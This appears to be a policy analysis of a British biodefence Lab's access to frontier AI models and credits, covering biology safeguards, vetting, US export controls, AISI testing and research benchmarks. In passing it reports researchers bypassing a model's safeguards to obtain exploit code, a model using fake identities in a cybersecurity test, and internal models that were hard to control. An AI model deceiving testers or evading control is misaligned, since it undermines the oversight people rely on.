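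Using an existing programme could have a drawback for the Lab, because OpenAI wants projects in Rosalind Biodefense to share or license their results for the greatest public benefit. This would suit a new vaccine method, but the Lab may need to keep some of its work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory secret. It would need an exception for that work if OpenAI applied the usual rule.

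### What credits cannot buy

The Lab will have to cover its other costs with its £100 million in public money, any philanthropic donations and whatever its partners contribute. Staff will probably be the largest of these costs. If the Lab employed a hundred people at an average cost of £120,000 a year, including pensions and other overheads, it would spend £60 million on staff over five years, leaving £40 million of the public money for everything else. Over the same period, the companies' credits would come to £400,000 per employee per year, more than three times the cost of employing each person.

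That imbalance may matter less if agents become able to do more research by themselves, but they would then generate more candidates to test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reported that the models had designed proteins intended to attach to particular targets. Laboratory tests found evidence of attachment for five targets. The models could produce the designs for the price of their tokens, but OpenAI needed laboratory experiments to find out which ones worked. Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a treatment, which must then prove safe and effective in people.

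Clinical trials are far more expensive than this kind of laboratory work. A large late-stage vaccine trial can cost more than the Lab's entire public budget of £100 million. The Lab will presumably leave such trials to drug companies and other funders and concentrate on finding candidates worth testing.

Surveillance also requires spending on physical work. Somebody must collect sewage or air samples, keep them cold, prepare them and run them through a sequencing machine before a model can interpret the results. If Britain collected too few samples to catch an outbreak early, more tokens would not help.

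Credits don't exempt the Lab from the companies' safeguards. Anthropic automatically sends many biology queries to a less capable model when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag them, regardless of the customer's credit balance.

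## Who decides which models the Lab may use, and can access be withdrawn?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide which of their models the Lab may use, and each can withdraw that access. The US government can also stop American companies from supplying a model abroad, as it did with Anthropic's two most capable models in June 2026. The British government has not announced any guarantee that would protect the Lab from either kind of withdrawal. The public versions of the best models block much of the biology the Lab will do, so the Lab needs the companies' continuing permission as well as their credits.

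### What the public models won't do

Anthropic supplies its most capable model in two versions. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable, but only vetted users can get Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

Fable's biology safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for restricted requests and harmful answers. When a classifier flags a biology request, one of Anthropic's less capable Claude Opus models answers instead of Fable, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The user may still get a good answer.

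Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers set to catch almost all biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from restricted questions, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. The updated Fable 5 could more often help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and could help doctors more with clinical tasks.

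The update would have done much less for the Lab. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and designing vaccines and antiviral drugs involves such subjects. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In September, it described the 85% improvement more narrowly, as applying to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

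Anthropic puts applications for its free research credits through a biosecurity assessment, but a biologist who passes and receives the credits could still be unable to use the company's best model for their research. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists, it told biologists and chemists that they would have to use its Opus-class models for now.

When OpenAI prepared to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public, it planned to limit the most sensitive biological capabilities to "trusted defenders".

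### The case for restricting biology, and the cost

Anthropic mainly argues that its best models could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give an attacker capabilities they could not find elsewhere. It also cited the US intelligence agencies' judgement, in their 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

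The evidence on Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's own tests, but the restriction makes sense even if the company isn't certain. A legitimate scientist who is blocked loses time or gets a worse answer, whereas a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

Good uses are also hard to tell from bad ones. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they protect against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can present a dangerous task as this kind of research, so a classifier that allows every plausible research request will sometimes help an attacker.

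Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it chose a broad filter to let people in other fields start using the model. At launch, it admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users had harmless requests blocked and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. Such interruptions are more serious for an agent that works for hours than for someone asking a single question. If a weaker model takes over halfway through an analysis, a scientist may have to repeat the work or check which model produced which result.

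Most of this burden falls on legitimate researchers, especially those whose work is closest to dangerous pathogens. A classifier can screen a request but usually can't reliably identify the person making it. Trusted access is meant to solve this by checking users before relaxing the filters for them.

### How an organisation gets trusted access

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes the process in some detail. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the model, so some of the rules may have changed, but those in the card give a good idea of what the Lab can expect.

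OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also chose not to run automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. It relies mainly on choosing its customers carefully, so it has good reason to be strict about who gets the model.

An applicant must first show OpenAI that it is eligible, with a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of research and the ability to control who uses the model. The Lab should meet the first two conditions easily. OpenAI opened Rosalind Biodefense, the programme named in its pledge, to qualified applicants from any country. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder based in Norway, was one of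 the first organisations to receive GPT-Rosalind.

OpenAI then asks applicants to Rosalind Biodefense about responsible use, biosecurity, security controls and whether their team is ready to do the work. It reviews applications as they arrive. It also verifies that non-government applicants are genuine organisations and runs compliance checks on them. Selected government bodies working on biosecurity or public health have a separate route.

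The Lab could fit either route, since it will be an independent non-profit with government funding and partners. OpenAI has presumably decided in principle to accept the Lab. But it would be hard to approve the security of an organisation that had no director, site or computer systems when the government announced it. Unless the Lab borrows another body's systems, it probably can't use the restricted models until it has hired people and built its own systems.

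Once approved, customers must limit GPT-Rosalind to authorised users who need it, give each user only the access their work requires, remove people who no longer need it, and guard against misuse by insiders. This could complicate the Lab's partnerships. A UK Health Security Agency scientist who joined a project for a month would need authorisation and could not use a colleague's account.

OpenAI continues to monitor customers after approving them. It relies on automated classifiers, unusual account activity, information from the customer and, in some cases, specialist reviewers. It looks for signs of weapons work, use that doesn't fit the approved purpose, and significant changes in who is using the model.

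That safeguard makes sense, but it could be awkward in an emergency. Suppose OpenAI had approved the Lab to study influenza and a new virus from another family began to spread. The Lab would suddenly be asking about a different pathogen, perhaps with dozens of new users from partner organisations. A monitoring system might flag this as a departure from the approved purpose. It would help if the Lab agreed in advance on a broad purpose and a quick way to add people.

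Specialist review could also let OpenAI staff read questions from the Lab's defence work. Anthropic has announced a possible solution for its enterprise customers, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, the customer controls the cloud infrastructure that stores the data needed to detect misuse, and by default carries out any human review. Anthropic did not mention organisations like the Lab in the announcement.

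If OpenAI finds a problem, it can request information, add monitoring, require the customer to fix its security, or narrow or revoke access. It therefore doesn't have to cut off a customer over one suspicious query. The system card does not mention a notice period or an appeal, though a private contract could include both. Without them, OpenAI could interrupt a project before settling the disagreement.

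### Anthropic's and Google's versions

Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Other safeguards stay in place, so someone approved for vaccine research doesn't automatically get looser rules on hacking.

Anthropic worked with the US government to set up access to Mythos for life scientists and enrol the first participants. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add more domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible. The Lab could therefore meet Anthropic's requirements and still have to wait for the US government.

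Google DeepMind made the weakest access commitment of the three companies, a tentative offer of Gemini and specialised science models. The Cabinet Office gave no criteria or dates for the offer.

Access to specialised models may be easier to secure, because companies sometimes let researchers download them. Google DeepMind, for example, lets academics request the weights of its protein model AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial use. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Google DeepMind could end a user's licence, but it couldn't switch off their copy. OpenAI and Anthropic run their frontier models on computers they control or rent, so they can cut off a customer immediately.

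| Company | Restricted models | Difference from its public models | Access for British organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind | Additional training in biology and fewer refusals | Qualified applicants from any country may apply |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos | Same model as Fable, with looser safeguards for approved work | US organisations only when Mythos 5.1 launched |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | Not stated | It "will look to" provide access to the Lab |

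### The June export controls

In June 2026, the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The temporary restrictions essentially banned foreign users from both models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Anthropic then suspended both models for all users, including Americans, possibly because it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones quickly enough.

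The dispute was about cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, as reported by DIGIT, Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that other models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

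To get the controls lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to its models. A group of American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, after the government approved them on 26 June. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), dated 3 July, announced the return of both models in its headline. DIGIT reported more precisely that Fable 5 was widely available again but that Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones.

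If the Lab had been operating at the time, it would have lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a cybersecurity problem it did not cause, even if it had passed every biosecurity check. The controls named only those two models, so it could probably have continued its work with Opus, with some loss of quality. It would also have kept its credits, but if they had an expiry date, it would have had less time to use them on the models it wanted.

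The US government also intervened in OpenAI's release that month, though less drastically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

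### Why did the AI Security Institute not get Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI for testing. The Financial Times reported the omission, and ITPro said this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access.

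Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1 were unclear at first. The Financial Times reported that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Some coverage also pointed to AISI's July findings that the previous model, Mythos 5, had used fake identities in a cybersecurity test, which might have given Anthropic a motive to avoid another examination. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not given a reason or linked its decision to those findings. The timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic was retaliating.

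A better-supported explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The next day, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The sources were anonymous, but they included officials from both governments, so the White House very likely did make the request.

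The American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, the US government may want time to fix its own systems before more people can use the model. But that reasoning applies less obviously to a close ally's testing body, which could help find the flaws.

It's less certain that the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and Anthropic's launch announcement said it was coordinating wider access with the US government. Both fit that explanation, but Anthropic declined to comment. The official also said it was American policy to review "every new frontier model" first. Yet the Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, at about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The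 US may have already finished reviewing Astra, or it may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

The request could have affected more than one model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when the article was published.

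On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access for safety testing. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the story, and Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain. Both relied on the Telegraph, so neither independently confirms the reversal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters.

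Later events suggest the report was right. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the successor Anthropic launched in November, and published results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It remains unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

### How secure is the Lab's access?

The reversal came 13 days before the government announced the Lab and concerned safety testing before release. The Lab will want to use models every day for research, probably for months or years after release, so AISI's early access does not guarantee the Lab any access.

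The more relevant precedent is Anthropic's decision to supply Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, even after launch. A British biosecurity lab with £100 million in Anthropic credits would have had to use Fable, which would have sent the lab's virology questions to Opus. Anthropic could have continued this arrangement for some time without breaking its promise of "trusted model access", because the promise does not specify a model or a date.

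Having several suppliers gives the Lab some protection. If Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos, the Lab could move work to GPT-Rosalind, provided that its staff had already tested both on the same tasks. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and Google DeepMind belongs to one, so an export rule covering a whole class of models could affect all three frontier suppliers at once. For systems that must work during an outbreak, the Lab will probably want a fallback model it can run itself, even a less capable one.

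The British government may be able to help by asking Washington for a standing exemption for biodefence work. It took up a similar problem with AISI's access, and the US changed course within weeks of Politico's report, although it's hard to know how much British pressure contributed. The government has not announced an exemption, and a future administration could cancel one, but even an agreed notice period would give the Lab time to finish urgent work.

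### If the best models stay inside the companies

The Lab could also miss out on a model because the company keeps it internal. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Internal tests had shown these models were hard to contain or control. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

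Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. The pause makes trusted access more valuable, because vetted organisations may be able to use models the public cannot buy. It could also mean a longer wait for everyone if Anthropic decides a model is too risky even for vetted organisations.

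OpenAI's promise of its "most capable relevant models" could refer to the best models it sells to the public, the best it gives to any vetted partner, or the best it has built. The third reading is the most generous but the least likely, since companies rarely promise outsiders products they haven't decided to release. OpenAI could keep a much stronger model to itself and reasonably argue that it had kept its promise.

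The word "relevant" matters too, because OpenAI's specialist biology model isn't always its strongest at a biological task. When OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, it expected GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses far more computing power per answer, to do better. A Lab scientist studying a virus could have good reason to want the general model with its biology safeguards relaxed.

The Lab should not necessarily want access to every internal model. If a company's own staff struggle to control a model, a new organisation working on dangerous pathogens would be a poor place to try it out. But other developers may eventually release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and early access could give the Lab time to prepare countermeasures.

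A more practical promise would be to give the Lab each new model as soon as the company gives it to any other outside organisation for biodefence. The company could still keep a dangerous model to itself, but the Lab would not have to wait behind American institutions doing similar work. The Lab could also check with those institutions whether the company was keeping the promise, whereas it cannot check which models exist inside the company.

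## What could the Lab do with these models?

The Lab could use language-model agents for much of the reading, programming and data analysis involved in spotting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. Specialised biology models may be more useful for predicting a protein's shape or designing a new protein. No model can collect sewage, grow cells or run a clinical trial, and this kind of work takes up most of the time between finding a new pathogen and protecting people from it.

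| Stage | Language-model agent | Specialised biology model | Work that neither can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | | | |
| Sampling | Suggest where to look | Little | Collect and transport samples |
| Sequencing | Check data quality | Little | Prepare samples and run machines |
| Finding an unusual signal | Run software, search records | Suggest what an unfamiliar gene does | Confirm the finding with a second test |
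| Alerting | Draft an assessment | Little | Decide what to do |
| **Countermeasures** | | | |
| Choosing a target | Review papers, analyse data | Predict protein structures | Study the pathogen |
| Designing candidates | Operate design software | Generate and rank designs | Little |
| Testing | Plan experiments, analyse results | Predict which designs will fail | Make candidates, test them in cells and animals |
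| Manufacture | Help with records and troubleshooting | Little | Build and run factories |
| Trials and approval | Draft protocols and applications | Little | Recruit and follow volunteers, judge safety |

### Detecting an outbreak

Detection starts with a sample, which in a hospital might be fluid from the lungs of a patient whose routine tests were negative. Guy's and St Thomas', an NHS trust in London, developed a metagenomic service that can identify the organisms in such a sample within about six hours. A sewage sample covers thousands of people, including those who have not seen a doctor, but it contains only traces of any one virus.

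Those traces limit what analysis can achieve. Suppose a new virus accounts for one in a hundred million genetic fragments in a sewage sample. A sequencing run that reads a billion fragments will pick up about ten from the virus, while a run that reads ten million will probably miss it. An agent can't find fragments that the machine never read, so the Lab might need to pay for more sequencing before better software would help.

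After sequencing, ordinary software removes human DNA and matches most of the remaining fragments to known organisms. An agent is more useful for the unmatched fragments. It could check whether they came from contamination, look for them in last month's samples, search public databases for related organisms and write up the results for an expert. A specialised protein model could help when a gene resembles nothing in the databases, because proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes and do similar jobs.

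Someone must then decide whether to raise the alarm. Suppose the Lab screens 500 samples a week and its system wrongly flags 1% of them. Officials would get about 260 false alarms a year, and would probably start to ignore them. If an agent's extra checks cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, there would be about 26 a year, few enough to investigate properly. The Lab would also have to measure how many real outbreaks the extra checks dismissed, which is harder because outbreaks of new pathogens are rare.

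OpenAI's action plan on biological threats, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), proposes using AI to combine clinical, genomic, agricultural and environmental information. In Britain, an AI agent might connect unusual pneumonia cases reported to the UK Health Security Agency with sick poultry reported to the Animal and Plant Health Agency in the same county. However good the model, this would work only if both agencies shared their data with the Lab promptly.

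### Developing a vaccine or treatment

Scientists first choose a target, usually a part of the pathogen that the immune system can recognise or a drug can block. They may already know the best target if a new virus belongs to a well-studied family. If it doesn't, an AI agent can review the literature on its nearest relatives, but researchers will still need experiments to find out which proteins matter.

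They then design candidates. One kind of specialised model can generate new proteins, and another can predict whether each would fold properly and attach to the target. An agent can run both, write the code that connects them and discard the weaker designs. The Lab would probably use both kinds together for most design work, so access to only one would limit that work.

Testing, manufacture and trials follow. OpenAI says developing a new drug usually takes roughly 10 to 15 years. Vaccines can be developed much faster in an emergency.

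### How well do the models do on research tasks?

OpenAI's broadest test of biological research skills is LifeSciBench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), 173 scientists with industry experience wrote the test's 750 tasks, each resembling a request to a knowledgeable colleague. Graders mark each answer against an average of 25 criteria, and a model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the marks. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, passed 36.1% of the tasks, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5, the general model on which OpenAI built it.

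OpenAI compared the same two models on three narrower tests in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*.

| Test | Subject | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Varied research tasks | 36.1% | 25.7% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into useful drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| LabWorkBench | How changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% |

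OpenAI designed all four tests and ran them on its own models. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues list their affiliations as OpenAI and Tacit Labs. Another 453 experts, who had not written the tasks, reviewed them and overwhelmingly judged them realistic. This is good evidence that the questions are sensible, but it isn't an independent test of the model.

The scores are also from June, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of GPT-Rosalind, which probably does better. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, published in November, describes the company's medicinal chemistry test more fully.

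Even so, the pattern of failures is useful to the Lab. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only LifeSciBench tasks, but 28.1% of those with files or web links. OpenAI found that models struggled to extract information from complicated figures and large sequence files, which are what a surveillance team works with. The pass rate was 24.0% when the answer had to be an exact sequence or structure, and 14.8% when it had to be a number. Strict marking may explain some of those failures, but a small error in a sequence can ruin an experiment.

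The specialised training made little difference in genomics, where GPT-Rosalind scored only 1.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, although it used 31% fewer tokens. The Lab may therefore do just as well with a strong general model for analysing surveillance data.

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a harder test that comes closer to the problem of telling a real signal from noise. In each of its 129 problems, an agent receives a messy dataset and has to work out what is wrong with it and reach a numerical answer. OpenAI simulated the data, so it knew the right answers. Its best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 28.7% of the problems, or 31.5% in a mode that uses more computing power. GPT-5 had scored below 5% when OpenAI began building the original, easier GeneBench. At that rate of improvement, OpenAI expected that models might solve nearly all the problems by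 the end of 2026.

Lex Flagel, a data scientist at the genetics company Gencove who reviewed some of the problems, said most of the agents seemed to fail when the data had flaws because they were not cautious enough. That is a serious weakness in outbreak detection, where a contaminated or mislabelled sample can look like a new pathogen.

Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, while an agent's attempt cost several dollars. How much time the Lab would save depends mainly on how often the agent is right and how long its work takes to check. If an analysis takes 30 hours by hand, a scientist would need 300 hours to do ten. If checking an agent's version takes five hours and the agent gets three of the ten right, the scientist would spend 50 hours checking and 210 hours redoing the other seven, or 260 in total. If the agent gets nine right, the total would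 fall to 80 hours.

### Evidence from real laboratories

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Such proteins, called binders, can be a starting point for treatments and diagnostic tests. A 16th target clumped together during testing and gave no usable result.

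Adaptyv, a company that tests proteins for other organisations, measured how strongly the designs attached. It received them anonymously and did not know which version of Claude had made each one, so the result is more convincing than if Anthropic had done the measuring. However, Anthropic took the targets from Adaptyv's earlier competitions and public test sets, so they were probably easier than a protein from a newly discovered pathogen. Claude also used publicly available design tools, so the result reflects both the agent and the specialised software.

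General models may come to need those tools less. The GPT-6 models that produced the protein designs OpenAI reported in November used reasoning and code. Only five months earlier, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had done poorly at a related task, designing DNA sequences that attach to particular proteins. It fell well short of OpenAI's target, which was to beat Ledidi, a free specialised method, in 80% of comparisons.

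Other studies have used AI to improve laboratory methods. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells, the laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. Scientific American reported that after two months and more than 36,000 tests, the system had cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal".

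It's hard to tell how much of that saving came from GPT-5 and how much from having a laboratory that could run 36,000 tests. The result may also be narrow because, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out, it came from a single protein. When the researchers tried twelve others, they could detect only six. People still had to handle the ingredients and help improve the procedures.

OpenAI also worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a standard method for copying DNA, and reported that GPT-5 made the method 79 times more efficient over several rounds of experiments. That could greatly help a laboratory held up by this step, but it would do little for one waiting on animal tests.

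In a study with Retro Biosciences, a start-up working on ageing, OpenAI used GPT-4b micro, a small model it had specialised for proteins. Retro tested the model's suggested versions of a natural protein in human cells, and OpenAI reported that more than 30% worked better than the original. The test was not independent, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

The most rigorous trial found no clear benefit from using AI models. In 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

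The Lab will employ experienced scientists and use much newer models, so the trial is a poor guide to what the Lab would gain. The trial does show that a model can do well on written questions without helping people much with laboratory work. The Lab could run its own version at modest cost by randomly assigning some projects to use agents and comparing how long projects take with and without them. The government could also use the results to judge whether the credits were helping.

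For now, OpenAI is testing more ordinary laboratory skills itself. In November, it published 100 routine tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, each requiring an agent to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI explained that tests built on figures from published papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that everyday work involves.

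### What Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research could add

Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research gave no monetary value for their contributions, but they could supply tools that £200 million of language-model credits might not replace. The Cabinet Office did not name any of the science models involved, so the best guide to which ones the Lab might get is what the two companies have already built.

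Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. Determining a structure by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold usually takes minutes. Researchers at the University of Oxford used it to help determine the shape of a malaria protein they were studying as a vaccine target. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This helps scientists judge whether an antibody or drug is likely to attach to the intended site.

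A chat model can explain what AlphaFold does and write code to run it, but it is trained mainly on text. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on experimentally determined structures, and AlphaFold outputs atomic positions with estimates of their reliability. Its predictions can still be wrong, especially for flexible proteins, and scientists can't tell from a correct structure alone whether a vaccine based on it will produce good immunity.

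AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changes to them would affect the activity of genes. The company trained it on human and mouse data, so it would not be much use for identifying a virus. But it could help explain why some patients become much sicker than others, which can point to treatments. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a British genetic study linked severe illness to a gene called TYK2, which supported testing the arthritis drug baricitinib. A large British trial later found that the drug reduced deaths. Finding a new use for an existing drug avoids most of the design work and some of the safety testing.

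Google's AI co-scientist is closer to a chat model. It uses several Gemini agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In an early test, researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, a question relevant to antibiotic resistance. In two days, it proposed the explanation they had reached after years of work but not yet published, though related findings they had published may have given it a strong hint. A research team could build something similar with Claude or GPT models, so the Lab would gain less from access to the co-scientist than from the structural and genetic models.

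Basecamp Research's main advantage is its data. The company collects genetic material from environments around the world, including many microbes missing from public databases, and trains its models on it. In January 2026, it announced a family of models called EDEN, which it had used to design new antimicrobial peptides, small proteins that kill bacteria. It reported that most of the peptides it tested in the laboratory worked, which is directly relevant to the Lab's search for treatments. The data could also help with detection, since an analyst who can match an unfamiliar genetic fragment to a harmless soil microbe doesn't need to investigate it further. The government has not said whether Basecamp will share its data as well as its models.

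Some specialised models are available without any pledge, including AlphaFold 3, which academics can use. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reported that Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, had released models that predict protein structures and analyse protein sequences, and a map of 6.8 billion proteins. The Lab may therefore gain most from Google DeepMind's scientists, who know where such models fail and could adapt them to pathogens that the original developers did not have in mind.

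Google may also keep its most valuable tools at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of Google. Isomorphic has raised more than $2 billion, according to Axios. Its models are not part of the pledge, and it has a commercial reason not to give them away.

### What GPT-Rosalind's first biodefence users are doing

OpenAI named four organisations when it launched Rosalind Biodefense in May, and they give some idea of how the Lab might use its access. OpenAI presented only Fourth Eon Biosecurity as a developer supported by the programme. The other three had received or were about to receive GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's wider work with governments and health organisations.

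Fourth Eon builds software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. Simple screening compares an order with a list of known threats, so it could miss an unfamiliar sequence that does the same thing as a known one. Fourth Eon tries to assess what a sequence would do, and planned to test GPT-Rosalind in systems that analyse orders and write detailed threat assessments. Screening is meant to prevent attacks, which is outside the Lab's first two tasks, but the Cabinet Office included prevention in the Lab's wider mission.

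Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, has the setup closest to what the Lab will need. It combines AI with supercomputers, simulation and its own experiments to design and evaluate countermeasures. Shankar Sundaram, who directs its Bioresilience Incubator, said staff were examining how AI could help them interpret data, choose stronger candidates and connect designs with experimental results.

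The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, an American research centre that does much of its work for the government, intended to build GPT-Rosalind into a protein-engineering system to screen altered enzymes faster, both for treatments and to help characterise emerging threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines, is working to have them ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. OpenAI said that CEPI's work included the Ebola outbreak under way at the time.

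OpenAI gave no results for these projects, most of which were just starting. In its June action plan, it promised to publish high-level findings where this would not help an attacker. The Lab could ask Livermore and CEPI what has worked without waiting for those findings. It would learn at least as much from a frank account of failed projects, which companies have less reason to publicise.

### Is model use the real bottleneck?

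The main objection to the arrangement is that biosecurity is short of data, laboratories and trial capacity, which the companies are not giving the Lab. Moderna, for example, settled on the sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. If an AI model had designed it instantly, people would have got it only a few days earlier.

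The arithmetic is similar for any process in which AI speeds up only some of the steps:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time affected + share of time affected ÷ speed-up of those steps)

If analysis and design take up 20% of a project and AI makes them ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.22 times faster. Even if they took no time at all, the project would be only 1.25 times faster. OpenAI accepts the basic point, writing that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems.

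OpenAI argues that analysis is also a bottleneck, because sequencing has become so cheap that researchers now struggle more to interpret data than to produce it. This is plausible for hospitals that already sequence patients' samples. It's less convincing for sewage, where finding a rare virus takes a lot of sequencing and a sampling network has to be set up first.

Better design can also save laboratory work. Suppose making and testing a protein costs £500 and the Lab wants ten that work. If one design in a hundred succeeds, the Lab will need to test about a thousand, costing £500,000. If one in ten succeeds, it will need to test about a hundred, costing £50,000, and its scientists will get their answer sooner. The saving shrinks at later stages, where designs fail for other reasons, such as being unstable or too expensive to manufacture.

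The strongest reply is that the Lab could use agents and specialised models to prepare vaccine designs long before an outbreak. Moderna could move so quickly in 2020 because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which protein to use and how to stabilise it. The Lab could do the same groundwork for many other virus families. It would have time to check the designs, and a mistake would waste money rather than lead to deaths. Trials would still take months, but scientists could begin them with a candidate they had already tested in animals.

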